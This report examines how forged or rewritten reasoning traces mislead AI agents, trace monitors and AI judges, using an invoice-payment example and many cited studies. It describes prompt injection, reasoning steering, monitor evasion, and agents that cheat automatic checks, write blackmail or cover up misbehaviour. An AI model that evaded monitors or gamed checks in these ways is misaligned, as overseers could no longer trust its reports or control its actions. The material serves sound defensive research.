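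The rise in surprisal shows only that strange text makes the next word harder to predict, whoever wrote it. The models' explanations are more informative. When a model commented on the strange text, it usually attributed it to a typing error, a joke of its own or a mistake in the user's question. After software inserted "rowboat" into an answer about the days of the week, one model apologised for writing it. If reasoning models treat forged steps the same way, a model could correct the step and approve or reject the invoice properly without alerting anyone to the attack.

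A model can report more when asked directly. Asvin G. and Lindsey had Llama 3.1 70B answer a prompt and then asked whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. In one case, they asked it to think of a food and started its answer with "Haggis is". In the five subject areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model assigned the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 56% to 99%. The researchers then replaced the model's cached activations for the prompt with those from a prompt that asked about the prefilled item, such as haggis. The text stayed the same, but the probability fell below 1% in four areas and to 16% in the fifth.

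The model therefore seems to compare the answer with what the prompt had led it to plan. When the researchers transferred only the part of the change that represented surprise, the model's verdict didn't change, so the verdict depends on a different mechanism from the drop in a model's uncertainty on its own text.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted a random word into Claude Opus 4.1's response. The model usually described the word as unintentional. When Lindsey also added the matching concept to the model's activations at an earlier point, it more often described the word as intentional and sometimes invented a reason for it.

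The model forms these plans from the prompt, and they aren't a stored copy of the original text. They can help it notice that a reply about haggis was inserted when it was going to choose pizza. They are less likely to help it notice a changed clause deep in a long trace, where it may have had no firm plan for the sentence.

### Frontier models

The best evidence on frontier models comes from *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a study with the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers asked each model harmless questions, such as whether the model preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept those it answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option, as the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier reply, and asked the model whether all the text was its own.

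With inserted reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 caught about 35% of edited cases and correctly accepted 100% of untouched ones, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the two rates) of 67.6%. With more help, such as permission to think before replying, it caught about 95% of edited cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also did better than chance. The other four models, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, almost never reported an edit.

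These figures are less impressive given how Opus 4.5 detected the inserted reasoning. The researchers couldn't write into its real reasoning channel, so they put the text between visible thinking tags in its reply. Of the explanations they examined for its detections, 97% cited an odd structure, mainly those tags, which it rarely writes for casual questions. A replayed reasoning block would arrive through the proper channel and would lack this clue.

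Noticing an edit and resisting it turned out to be largely separate. These are the approximate results for Opus 4.5 with inserted reasoning:

| | Returned to its own preference | Followed the inserted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Said that some text was not its own** | 24% | 11% |
| **Said that all the text was its own** | 25% | 40% |

In a quarter of cases the model went back to its usual answer but said the inserted text was its own, and in another 11% it denied writing the text but followed it. When another model reworded the inserted text, the Claude models flagged it far more often but were about as likely to follow it. Whether they resisted depended mostly on whether the text argued against their usual preference. An agent with no settled view on a supplier's bank account would have no usual answer to return to.

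A warning in the system prompt raised Opus 4.5's detection by 24 to 28 points and its resistance by 17 to 45 points, but in one condition it also made the model depart from its own unedited text 12% of the time, up from 1%. A warning did little for two other models in a quick test with forged reasoning in the user's message. Telling the model to look out for spoofed reasoning left the attack's success rate at 96% for gpt-oss-20b and lowered it only from 97% to 92% for gpt-oss-120b.

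Results from longer conversations are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 histories in which it appeared to have behaved badly, and it disowned 88% of them. They had no genuine examples of the model behaving badly for comparison, so it may disown any bad conduct, including its own. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the coding work it saw, including most of its own successful work. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim work that had succeeded.

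A more controlled test replaced single replies within fixed conversations. Opus 4.6 was the best of 14 models at detecting the replacements, with an AUC of 0.80. But when simply asked to continue, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by Africa, Souly and colleagues that shares some authors with this study, likewise describes the ability as inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous.

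### When developers edit the trace

Developers and safety researchers edit traces for good reasons. They corrupt steps to measure faithfulness, shorten traces to save money, and remove steps that might lead to unsafe answers. In some safety tests, they start a model partway through a harmful plan to see whether it continues.

A model that recognises such a test may behave better than it otherwise would, leading its developer to overestimate its safety. The same problem could affect studies of how models recover from errors, since a model may respond differently to its own mistake than to a step it suspects someone else wrote. This is probably a small concern for open models, because they rarely notice edits unless warned.

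Editing a model's reasoning as it is written can also steer the model. Researchers inserted fixed sentences into the reasoning of three models, including DeepSeek-R1, while the models were producing it. The aims included reducing blackmail in an invented workplace scenario and cheating on tests. Inserting the sentences at random points generally worked better than replacing particular phrases, and regenerating unwanted passages had little effect. *Thought Branches*, by contrast, found that text from outside barely changed a model's behaviour, while alternatives the model generated itself did change it. Repetition may explain part of the difference, because the steering sentences appeared about ten times, spread across the trace, whereas *Thought Branches* replaced one sentence.

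In one steering run, DeepSeek-R1 twice reasoned back towards refusing a fraudulent request, and it complied only after a second edit. The researchers were using the technique to cause harm in order to test how far it could go. A model trained to reject every reasoning step it didn't write would resist that attack, but it would also reject a developer's inserted reminder to consider what is ethically right.

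Asvin G. and Lindsey write that a model's sensitivity to prefills could become a defence against attacks that use them. But they also note that when a developer prefills good reasoning, the model is in an unfamiliar state and may not behave as it would if it had reasoned that way unaided. Developers can reduce this problem by making the edit less noticeable. Wang and colleagues found that inserted text was harder to detect when its writer had imitated examples of the target model's own replies, a method that attackers can also use.

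### Limits on testing and training

Several frontier providers don't let customers write into a model's turn, which blocks one route for attackers but also keeps outsiders from running these tests. Wang and colleagues tried 75 combinations of model and provider, and only 23 properly continued a prefilled reply. Anthropic has rejected prefills since Claude 4.6, so outsiders can't repeat the Opus 4.5 reasoning test on its current models. Outsiders can still alter earlier replies in a conversation, but only a developer can test edits to the hidden reasoning.

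Napa and colleagues tested models as released and think further training might improve detection. Research on a related skill, noticing changes to a model's activations, suggests there is room to improve. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected concepts injected into their activations about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. It also cites a study in which accurate information about how introspection works raised another model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%. But in other work it cites, fine-tuning a model to detect such changes made it worse at refusing harmful requests.

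Even a low rate of false alarms could be a problem in practice. In the preference test, Opus 4.5 never disowned its own untouched text, but if that result is based on the roughly 650 questions it qualified for, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.5%. If a company processed 10,000 invoices and one involved a forged step, the model could raise up to 50 false alarms and, at the 35% detection rate, would have about a one-in-three chance of catching the forged step.

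## Can a monitor catch manipulation by reading the trace?

A monitor, the separate person or model that reads a trace, may notice a bad step that the agent accepted, because it doesn't have to continue from the altered text. Monitors are good at catching bad intentions stated openly in a trace, but much worse at catching bad decisions with reasonable-sounding justifications, which are what an attacker would aim for. If tampering is rare, most of a monitor's alarms will be false, even if the monitor is fairly accurate.

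### How a trace monitor works

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists what monitoring should detect: mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) uses a typical monitor, a small model that reads the question, the trace, the answer and a description of what to look for, in this case an answer chosen because of a planted hint. It returns a yes-or-no verdict and a score from 0 to 1. Other monitors also read an agent's actions, such as its commands or payments, and some read only the actions.

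The monitor's owner has to choose the score at which the monitor flags a trace. METR (2026) sets this threshold so that the monitor flags 5% of innocent runs, those in which the agent did only its assigned task. Suppose the company in the invoice example runs its agent on 1,000 genuine invoices, and the fiftieth-highest score is 0.42. The monitor would then flag any trace that scores at least 0.42. A lower threshold would catch more tampering but delay more genuine payments.

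Manipulation can leave different signs in a trace, and each one requires the monitor to know something different:

| What the trace contains | Invoice example | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| A bad intention | The agent writes that it will approve the payment and hide the changed account | The trace |
| An invalid step | The agent notes that the account changed four days ago, then states that the account is the same as before | The trace and the documents |
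| A changed standard | The agent states that only changes in the past two days count as recent | The company's real policy, from a source the attacker can't alter |

Bad intentions are the easiest to spot, but an agent misled by an attacker usually has none. It is trying to do its job with a false belief about the supplier or the policy. The trace is more likely to show a bad intention when the planted text orders the agent to do something it recognises as wrong.

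According to *CoT monitoring is blind exactly where autonomy lives*, an unsigned research note, Duzan, Stickland and colleagues nudged seven frontier models towards one option in an August 2026 experiment. Some nudges were direct instructions to favour the option and conceal the reason, and others were casual remarks. Monitors caught 60% to 94% of the changed choices after a direct instruction, because the models often repeated the instruction in their reasoning. The paper's title describes monitoring as potentially unreliable when the influence is implicit, and implicit influence is closer to how a planted policy works.

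### Checking each step

A monitor that looks for invalid steps can go through the trace one step at a time. For each step it estimates

v_i = P(step i is valid | x, r_1, ..., r_(i−1))

where x is the input and r_1 to r_(i−1) are the steps before it. The software then combines these values into a score for the whole trace, either by multiplying them or by taking the lowest.

Whether a monitor multiplies the step values or takes the lowest one matters when only one step is bad. Suppose a clean trace has 100 steps, each with a value of 0.99. The product is about 0.37. A ten-step trace with one suspicious step at 0.40 and nine at 0.99 also has a product of about 0.37. The lowest values, 0.99 and 0.40, clearly separate the two traces, and the reviewer can see which step to check.

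Checking each step works best when a program can do it. A calculator, for example, would catch the corrupted equation 40 − 7 = 89. For ordinary prose, the checker is usually another language model, which makes its own mistakes. In the experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded its own work and reported illogical steps on most of the questions where people had not confirmed any.

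Small error rates also add up over a long trace. If a checker wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps and its errors are independent, it will reject at least one step in 87% of clean traces with 200 steps. To flag only 5% of those traces, it could wrongly reject no more than about one in 3,900 sound steps. Reasoning models make this harder because they often try something, find that it is wrong and start again, so the checker has to distinguish errors the model abandoned from errors the answer depends on.

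In the invoice example, the altered step states that this supplier often changes banks. Nothing earlier in the trace contradicts this, so a consistency check might pass it. A stricter checker could require a source for every factual claim and find that the supplier's record shows no earlier changes. But it would also flag steps that relied on ordinary background knowledge. And if the attacker had put the claim in the invoice, the step would have a source. The checker would then have to assess whether an invoice is good evidence about the company that sent it.

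### Why a changed standard is harder to catch

If the agent accepts the planted two-day policy, it can correctly conclude that the four-day-old account change isn't recent and approve the payment. A checker that examines whether each step follows from the last would find nothing wrong, because the only fault is in the premise.

An honest trace could look much the same as a manipulated one. The company told its agent to flag recent changes without defining "recent", so the agent has to choose a definition in every run. A monitor with the same instructions has no better definition to check the agent's against. If the monitor also reads the invoice, it may accept the planted policy for the same reason the agent did. Models often accepted the false criteria that Liu and colleagues planted, and a monitor built on a similar model could do the same.

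The remedy is to give the monitor the policy directly from the company's files and tell it that nothing in an invoice can change the policy. This helps less with a rule about "suspicious" invoices, because no file fully defines what counts as suspicious.

Some tests make manipulation look easier to catch than it is. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a monitor built on GPT-5.4 correctly classified all 22 cases when checking whether an expert's supposed opinion had changed a model's answer. But the monitor also had the correct answers to the questions, which a company checking an invoice wouldn't have. The study found no single place in the model that controlled the opinion's effect, so even a monitor's perfect score doesn't show that the traces are faithful.

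### The case for monitoring

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that models have to use the written chain of thought as working memory on hard tasks, so a plan for complicated misbehaviour is likely to appear there in plain language. They called this opportunity for monitoring fragile because changes in training or model design could remove it, and they recommended monitoring traces as one safeguard among several.

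In March 2025 OpenAI reported that its monitor detected an agent's cheating far more effectively when it could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. A bug hidden in 10,000 lines of code is hard to find by reading the code, but easier if the agent has written that it intends to cheat. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) discusses recent cases in which AI agents hacked other companies. The agents left a lot of evidence in their reasoning traces and logs, which made the misbehaviour much easier to notice.

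A monitor would be less useful if models could write anything in their traces and still solve the task. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, tested this on 13 reasoning models. The researchers added an instruction about the reasoning to each of more than 13,000 tasks from existing tests, such as to reason only in lowercase letters, avoid certain words or end every sentence with a given word. A model's score was the share of its traces that followed the instruction.

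The scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote that they were failing to follow the instruction, then kept failing. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold in one 7-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. OpenAI concluded that this kind of control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time.

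OpenAI acknowledges that this conclusion depends on how well the test represents real concealment. A model that can't keep to lowercase letters might still be able to leave out one awkward fact. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, also found that part of the difficulty is getting started. When they influenced how the reasoning began and gave the models examples, average compliance rose by 34 to 41 percentage points. Most of the gain was in adding or restyling text. Leaving information out matters more for concealment, but those results varied more between models.

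A more basic limitation for tampering is that the OpenAI study measured whether a model can disguise its own reasoning. An attacker who forges a step chooses every word of it, so the model's lack of control doesn't hinder the attack. A model misled by planted text also isn't hiding anything. A model's low control over its reasoning therefore protects mainly against planted instructions that require concealment, which is consistent with the high detection rates Duzan and colleagues found for direct orders.

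Newer models also seem harder to monitor than those in the March study. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have gained more control over what their reasoning shows. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that some properties monitors rely on are weakening faster than UK AISI expected.

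### Traces that mislead their readers

A trace can also make a failed run look successful. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested this on AI judges, models that decide whether an agent completed its task. The researchers took 800 runs of agents using websites for tasks such as shopping or booking a hotel. They had a model rewrite the agents' reasoning but left the actions and screenshots unchanged. Nine models then judged both versions.

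In one run, the task was to book a hot-spring hotel from 30 March, but the agent clicked on 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly judged the run a failure. In the rewritten reasoning, the agent had selected 30 March and the system had confirmed it. Gemini then judged the run a success, although its input still included the click on the wrong date.

The researchers measured how often each judge accepted a failed run. Rewriting the trace to claim progress that hadn't happened raised this rate the most on average. Such claims raised GPT-4o's rate by 27 points, from about 29% to 56%. The study's headline figure of "up to 90%" appears to describe relative increases like this one. o4-mini was much more accurate before any rewrites, and its largest reported rise was from about 6% to 14%. Changing only the style, for instance to sound more confident, typically added 5 to 10 points.

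One kind of rewrite quietly redefined the task so that partial work seemed to meet the goal. This kind is the closest to a changed standard, and on average it fooled judges less often than false claims of progress did. The study therefore doesn't support the view that changed standards are the hardest to catch. However, the judges could compare the redefined task with the user's original request, and a monitor without a clear policy would have no such reference.

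A trace can also mislead without stating anything false about what happened. *A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026) studied 1,095 runs in which a coding agent had cheated by passing an automatic check without doing the work. In about 77% of the runs, the commands revealed the cheating. In the other 23%, a monitor that used the reasoning caught it, while one that saw only the actions missed it.

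The researchers had a model rewrite the reasoning in these harder runs to sound like honest engineering, without changing any commands or outputs. The share of runs that a Claude Sonnet 4.6 monitor caught fell from 96% to 4%. In a random sample that included the easier runs, it fell only from 98% to 73%. The overall figure makes the monitor look fairly effective, even though it missed nearly all the rewritten runs in which the reasoning was the main clue.

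Part of this drop follows from the choice of runs. If only the reasoning reveals the cheating, rewriting the reasoning to hide it is bound to help the agent escape detection. But an ordinary paraphrase lowered the catch rate only from 91% to 85%, whereas the harmful rewrites changed the agent's apparent intention.

The rewritten traces described the commands and outputs about as accurately as the originals, so a monitor that looked for contradictions between the reasoning and the actions caught almost none of them. Another monitor was told to distrust the reasoning and judge only whether the commands did the job, but its average suspicion score still fell from 0.84 to 0.14 when the reasoning was rewritten and the commands stayed the same. Hiding the reasoning from a monitor is therefore safer than telling the monitor to ignore it, although in these runs a monitor that saw only the commands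 also missed the cheating. A monitor shown two examples of such rewrites caught 20%.

Agents that cheated in live tests were much easier to catch. Shiromani and Richter told three models to cheat on 27 tasks and set each model's alarm threshold using its own honest work. The monitor caught all 127 cheating runs, and still caught 124 after the same kind of rewrite. In most of those runs, the actions revealed the cheating. The near-total failure in the first experiment therefore applies to selected cases and doesn't describe how agents usually behave.

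In both studies, the rewriting came after the agent had acted, so it could mislead only the monitor. A step forged during a live run also has to influence the agent, so the attacker can't choose its wording for the monitor alone. But a justification that convinces the agent may well convince a monitor built on a similar model.

### Can stricter monitors resist this?

*Gaming the Judge* tested several ways to make judges harder to fool. Warning them not to trust the agent's reasoning cut the effect of false progress claims from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini. For Pixtral 12B, a smaller model, the effect fell only from 36 to 32. Giving the judges a list of requirements to check helped some of them. Taking a majority vote over many judgements or letting a judge reason for longer also helped some, but neither removed the problem.

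The stricter judges also rejected more runs that had succeeded, so their recall, the share of successful runs they recognised, fell by 10 to 20 points. The researchers suspect that the warnings mostly made the judges more likely to reject any run, successful or not. If so, a company could get a similar result by lowering its alarm threshold.

Removing the reasoning altogether prevents a forged trace from persuading the judge, but it also removes useful information. Without the reasoning, most of the judges recognised fewer successful runs, with o4-mini losing about 13 points. A click or command can be hard to interpret without knowing what the agent was trying to do.

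It may work better to give the monitor evidence that the agent didn't write. In *A False Average*, information from outside the trace was the only defence that helped much. For the hotel booking, this could be the confirmation page, and for the invoice, the supplier's account history from the company's database.

### Reading a summary instead of the trace

Customers of closed models often have only a summary of the reasoning to give a monitor, and that summary may be wrong. Panfilov and colleagues found summaries that misstated the hidden reasoning, although some mismatches could come from errors in recovering it. The recovered reasoning was also much more detailed than the summaries, so even an accurate summary leaves out most of what a monitor could use.

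Suppose the invoice agent notes the new account number in its trace, claims that such changes are routine for this supplier and concludes that the payment can go ahead. A model might summarise the trace as "Checked the order number, amount and payment details." Nothing in that summary is obviously false, but it omits the claim that led the agent to approve the payment. If the model instead wrote that the agent had considered the account change and found it routine, a careful reader would probably stop the payment. Whether the customer's monitor works could therefore depend on how the summarising model words its summary.

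A monitor that reads only the final answer has even less information than one that also reads the trace, but reading both can still miss manipulation. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, neither the trace nor the answer acknowledged the hint in 11.8% of the cases where it had an influence.

Hiding the trace also splits the information a monitor needs. The provider can read the full trace but probably doesn't know the company's payment policy or suppliers. The company knows these things but sees only the summary. A provider's monitor is therefore well placed to catch an openly stated plan to steal data, but poorly placed to recognise a false claim about what counts as a recent change. A company that runs an open-weight model can combine both kinds of information if it has the staff and computing power.

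### Most alarms will be false

Suppose a monitor catches 60% of tampered traces and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and that one trace in 1,000 has been tampered with. In 100,000 traces, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tampered** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| **Clean** | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| **Total** | 5,055 | 94,945 | 100,000 |

Only 60 of the 5,055 alarms are real, or about one in 84. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of tampering after an alarm, produces the same figure:

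P(tampered | alarm) = (0.60 × 0.001) / (0.60 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.012

An alarm still raises the probability of tampering about 12-fold. But if a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, the company pays for seven hours of review for every tampered trace it finds. After dozens of false alarms in a row, the reviewer may start to approve flagged payments without much thought.

Even if the monitor caught every tampered trace, only one alarm in 51 would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would help more. With the catch rate still at 60%, about one alarm in nine would be real. The company should therefore measure false alarms on its own clean traces instead of relying on a published rate. Shiromani and Richter aimed for 5% but got 8.4% with their main monitor, because its scores came in coarse steps. At 8.4% and a 60% catch rate, one alarm in 141 would be real.

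The company can also choose which traces to monitor. Suppose 5,000 of its 100,000 invoices involve a changed bank account and all 100 tampered traces are among them. If the monitor reads only those 5,000 traces and its error rates stay the same, it still catches 60 tampered traces but raises just 245 false alarms, so about one alarm in five is now real. However, the false-alarm rate could be higher in this group, since honest traces about changed accounts may also look suspicious. The company would also miss any tampering aimed at something else, such as the amount.

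A second monitor could filter out false alarms, but its errors are unlikely to be independent of the first monitor's. In *A False Average*, the same rewritten reasoning fooled monitors from different developers. If the errors were independent, and the company reviewed only the traces that both monitors flagged, about one alarm in eight would be real, though the monitors would catch only 36 of the 100 tampered traces. A second monitor would help more if it checked the supplier's records instead of rereading the same trace.

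The 60% catch rate is an average too, and an attacker can target the cases the monitor catches least often. If it caught only 4% of those, as it did with the rewritten reasoning, it would flag tampered traces slightly less often than clean ones, so a flag would not be evidence of tampering.

People reviewing alarms face the same problem as the monitor if they only reread the trace. The claim that a supplier often changes banks may sound as plausible to them as it did to the agent. They should check it against something the attacker can't write to, for example by phoning the supplier on a number from an older record. For agents that might be covering up their own misbehaviour, Rein similarly advises treating their transcripts as untrusted input and protecting the systems that record and display them.

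Reviewers also can't assume that an unflagged trace is free of tampering. In the example, the monitor misses 40 tampered traces, so the lack of an alarm lowers the chance of tampering only from one in 1,000 to about one in 2,400. UK AISI used a monitor to count cheating attempts in its own tests. To estimate how many the monitor missed, it ran the monitor on examples that people had found by hand, and it treated the monitor's counts as minimums. A company could similarly add harmless test cases with known tampering to its invoices and count how many the monitor and the reviewers find.

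## Can internal signals or repeated runs reveal manipulation?

A monitor that reads a trace has to judge text that an attacker may have written. Two other kinds of method depend less on the trace's content. One checks the model's activations for signs that the reasoning is unfaithful or wrong. The other repeats the decision with and without the suspect text and counts how often the answer changes. Repeated runs can show that the text changed a decision, but not whether it should have. Activation methods detect unfaithful reasoning better than chance, but researchers have tested most of them only on that task, and a manipulated trace can still be faithful.

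### Reading a trace through activations

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, built a detector that they call VERITAS. It works like this:

1. An open model, either Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.1 8B, reads a question and a finished trace, and software records its activations at each layer.
2. The software divides the trace into five phases and averages the activations within each phase, which gives one average per layer and phase.
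3. For questions that have both a faithful and an unfaithful trace, it subtracts the unfaithful averages from the faithful ones.
4. It finds the words that best match each difference. The team calls these words anchors.
5. For a new trace, it measures how strongly the activations point towards the anchors, in which layers and phases, and how this changes along the way. A simple classifier turns these measurements into a probability that the trace is faithful.

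Step 4 needs a way to translate activations into words. For each layer ℓ, the team calculated a matrix:

J_ℓ = E[ Σ_(t′ ≥ t) ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t) ]

Here h_(ℓ,t) stands for the activations at layer ℓ and token t, L is the last layer, and E is an average over ordinary Wikipedia text. The matrix describes how a small change at layer ℓ affects the last layer, at that token and all later ones. The last layer determines which word the model writes, so the matrix links activations in the middle of the network to words the model is likely to write. Activations in faithful traces were linked more strongly to words such as "text", "provided" and "assess".

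The labels came from two benchmarks. In BonaFide, every trace ends in the answer suggested by a misleading hint, and counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint. In FaithCoT-Bench, experts read traces and marked those whose reasoning seemed to come after the answer or not to support it. These are the results, where guessing would score 50%:

| Test set | Traces | Balanced accuracy with Qwen3 | Balanced accuracy with Llama 3.1 |
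|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide (planted hints) | 1,016 | 85.2% | 88.4% |
| FaithCoT-Bench: algebra | 354 | 76.5% | 72.0% |
| FaithCoT-Bench: logic | 400 | 71.9% | 68.8% |
| FaithCoT-Bench: common misconceptions | 389 | 76.8% | 77.3% |
| FaithCoT-Bench: biology | 161 | 64.1% | 62.1% |

On average, VERITAS scored more than 9 points above the best alternative for each model. It also easily beat language models that judged the text, but these had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. On BonaFide with Qwen3, a much simpler probe on the last token of the trace reached 81.9%.

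VERITAS kept 88% to 90% of its balanced accuracy when it was trained on one FaithCoT-Bench set and tested on another. Its average was about 72%, so keeping 89% of that means a score of 64%. Guessing scores 50%, so the detector lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing. A classifier trained on Llama's activations and applied to Qwen's kept 81% to 89% of its balanced accuracy, for a score of roughly 56% to 60%.

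The activations also mostly don't come from the model that did the reasoning. Ten models wrote the BonaFide traces and four wrote the others, and Qwen3 or Llama then read them. VERITAS therefore usually measures how a second model processes the finished text. This lets it work on traces from models whose weights are secret, but the second model's activations are weak evidence about how the first model reached its answer. VERITAS also can't be used to identify who wrote a step, because identical text produces identical activations.

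VERITAS should pass the manipulated invoice trace because the trace is faithful, even though someone altered it. VERITAS might still detect something unusual about forged text, but the team didn't test this.

### Checking the computation behind each step

A more ambitious approach is to map the computation that produces each step. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta and the University of Edinburgh did this for Llama 3.1 8B in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), using a method they call circuit-based reasoning verification (CRV). They first replaced part of each layer with a substitute network in which only a few units are active at a time, which makes each unit easier to interpret. For each step, they then drew a graph of which units influenced which others, and they trained a classifier to recognise the graphs of wrong steps.

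In one example, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9 correctly, but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding the remaining 7. CRV flagged the step, and the graph pointed to a multiplication-related unit that was active too early. When the researchers switched this unit off, the model did the addition first and reached the right answer, 147.

CRV worked well on synthetic arithmetic, with an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.76 for the best alternative. On grade-school word problems its AUC was only 0.70, and catching 95% of the wrong steps would mean also flagging about 80% of the correct ones. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.57 on word problems, close to guessing. Training on all the tasks together restored most of the performance, so a company would need examples of errors in its own kind of task. The researchers say the method takes too much computation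 for routine use.

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes CIE-Scorer, a successor to CRV that uses fewer computing resources because it traces only the most informative tokens in each sentence. CIE-Scorer builds one graph from the model's internal computation and another from the model's representation of the written sentences. A larger distance between the two graphs means the trace is more likely to be unfaithful. CIE-Scorer used about half as much memory as CRV, which ran out of memory on two of the four FaithCoT-Bench sets.

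CIE-Scorer's accuracy was between 69% and 78%. But 68% of the logic traces and 77% of the algebra traces in the full benchmark are faithful, so a detector that called every trace faithful would be about as accurate on those two sets. The proportion of faithful traces may be different in the sample that Shen and colleagues used, and their other scores show that CIE-Scorer does find unfaithful traces. It transferred poorly to and from algebra.

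CRV checks for errors in computation, and CIE-Scorer checks for reasoning that doesn't match the computation. A false claim that a supplier often changes banks might not involve either problem, because the model may process the claim normally and then act on it.

Some activation research involves deliberate attacks, including the role probes that detect text impersonating a user. *Readable Before Actionable* compared agent runs that a planted command had hijacked with runs that had resisted it. Shifting the activations along the difference between the two reduced the attack's success at the planted text or just before the agent acted, but had little effect at random positions. Shifts that worked against one channel of attack transferred poorly to others. The study's probe for instructions didn't by itself show which internal change would alter the agent's action, so it may be possible to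 detect an attack reliably without having a reliable way to stop it.

### Resampling from a chosen step

The second family of methods needs no access to activations. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how much each sentence in a trace affects the answer. Like Du and colleagues, they reran the model from chosen points, but they compared 100 continuations that kept the original sentence with 100 in which the model wrote a new one in its place. The importance of sentence S_i is the difference between the two sets of answers:

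importance(S_i) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T_i ≉ S_i) ‖ p(A) ]

- A is the answer when the model continues from S_i.
- A′ is the answer when it writes another sentence, T_i, instead.
- T_i ≉ S_i means that only replacements with a different meaning count.
- D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart.

In the made-up invoice example, the agent approves 95% of the time after a lax step and 1% of the time after a cautious one, so the lax step has an importance of about 4.2 bits. This measure doesn't show whether the step made approval more or less likely. For a yes-or-no decision, the difference of 94 percentage points is easier to use.

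The study covered 20 traces from one 14-billion-parameter model on ten mathematics problems. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more than calculations, probably because the calculations mostly followed from the plan. When the researchers instead interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer, calculations appeared to matter most, so the most important step depends on how researchers measure importance.

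Models also tend to restate a removed idea later. *Thought Branches* resamples until the idea stays out of the rest of the trace, and counts the attempts. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts. Planning statements were harder to remove, but removing them had large effects.

Resampling could help an investigator who already suspects a step. If the model almost never writes anything similar when resampled, and the decision depends on the step, it deserves a closer look. But a genuine insight, such as a model finding its own sign error, can also be rare and change the decision.

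Searching a whole trace for suspicious steps is harder because a test that is wrong 5% of the time would make about 20 of 400 steps look important by chance. Du and colleagues reduce this problem by looking for lasting changes in the likely answer. By that standard, only 1.8% of steps mattered in one small model with its thinking mode off.

Manipulation may also leave no suspicious step to find. When Du and colleagues gave a small model moral questions with a hint about the answer, only 15% of its reasoning traces contained a step that mattered, compared with 58% without the hint. The hint had largely settled the answer before the reasoning began. Planted text in an invoice could settle a decision in the same way, and because resampling leaves the invoice in place, every continuation would then lead to approval.

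### Deciding again from a clean context

The simpler check is to remove the suspect text and have the agent make the decision again from the beginning. The company also has to remove the earlier reasoning, as another experiment in *Thought Branches* shows. The researchers took 40 questions where a hint had changed a model's answers but the trace didn't mention the hint. They removed the hint, gave the model part of the old trace, and let it continue.

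The model gave the hinted answer more often when more of the old reasoning was kept. The bias usually built up gradually rather than coming from a single sentence. The model had also written "Wait" 30% less often when it could see the hint.

The company also has to remove any notes or summaries the agent wrote after reading the text. *AgentSentry* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, is based on the observation that planted text can change an agent's stored information and affect its actions only later. Each time a tool returns a result, the defence restores a saved copy of the agent's state and reruns the next step with different inputs. These reruns have no side effects, which is essential for an agent that makes payments.

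### An invented example: forty runs

Suppose the invoice contains a paragraph about bank details that the company finds suspicious. It runs the agent 20 times with the paragraph and 20 times without it, starting afresh each time and blocking any real payments:

| | Approved | Flagged for a person |
|---|---|---|
| **With the paragraph** | 18 | 2 |
| **Without the paragraph** | 3 | 17 |

The approval rate is 90% with the paragraph and 15% without it, a difference of 75 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 46 to 87). If the paragraph made no difference, a difference this large would occur about three times in a million, so the company can be confident that the paragraph changes the agent's decision.

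The table doesn't prove that anyone planted the paragraph. Suppose it is a genuine note from the company's finance team, saying that someone phoned the supplier and confirmed the new account. The agent should then approve the payment with the note and flag it without the note, so an honest document could produce the same table. Removing the purchase order, which is a legitimate document, would probably also reduce approvals to almost none.

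The example traces the decision to one paragraph, which narrows the investigation. Someone then has to check whether the paragraph is true and whether its source has the authority to influence payments. If the paragraph states a company policy but came from the supplier's invoice, its source lacks that authority, whatever the agent did.

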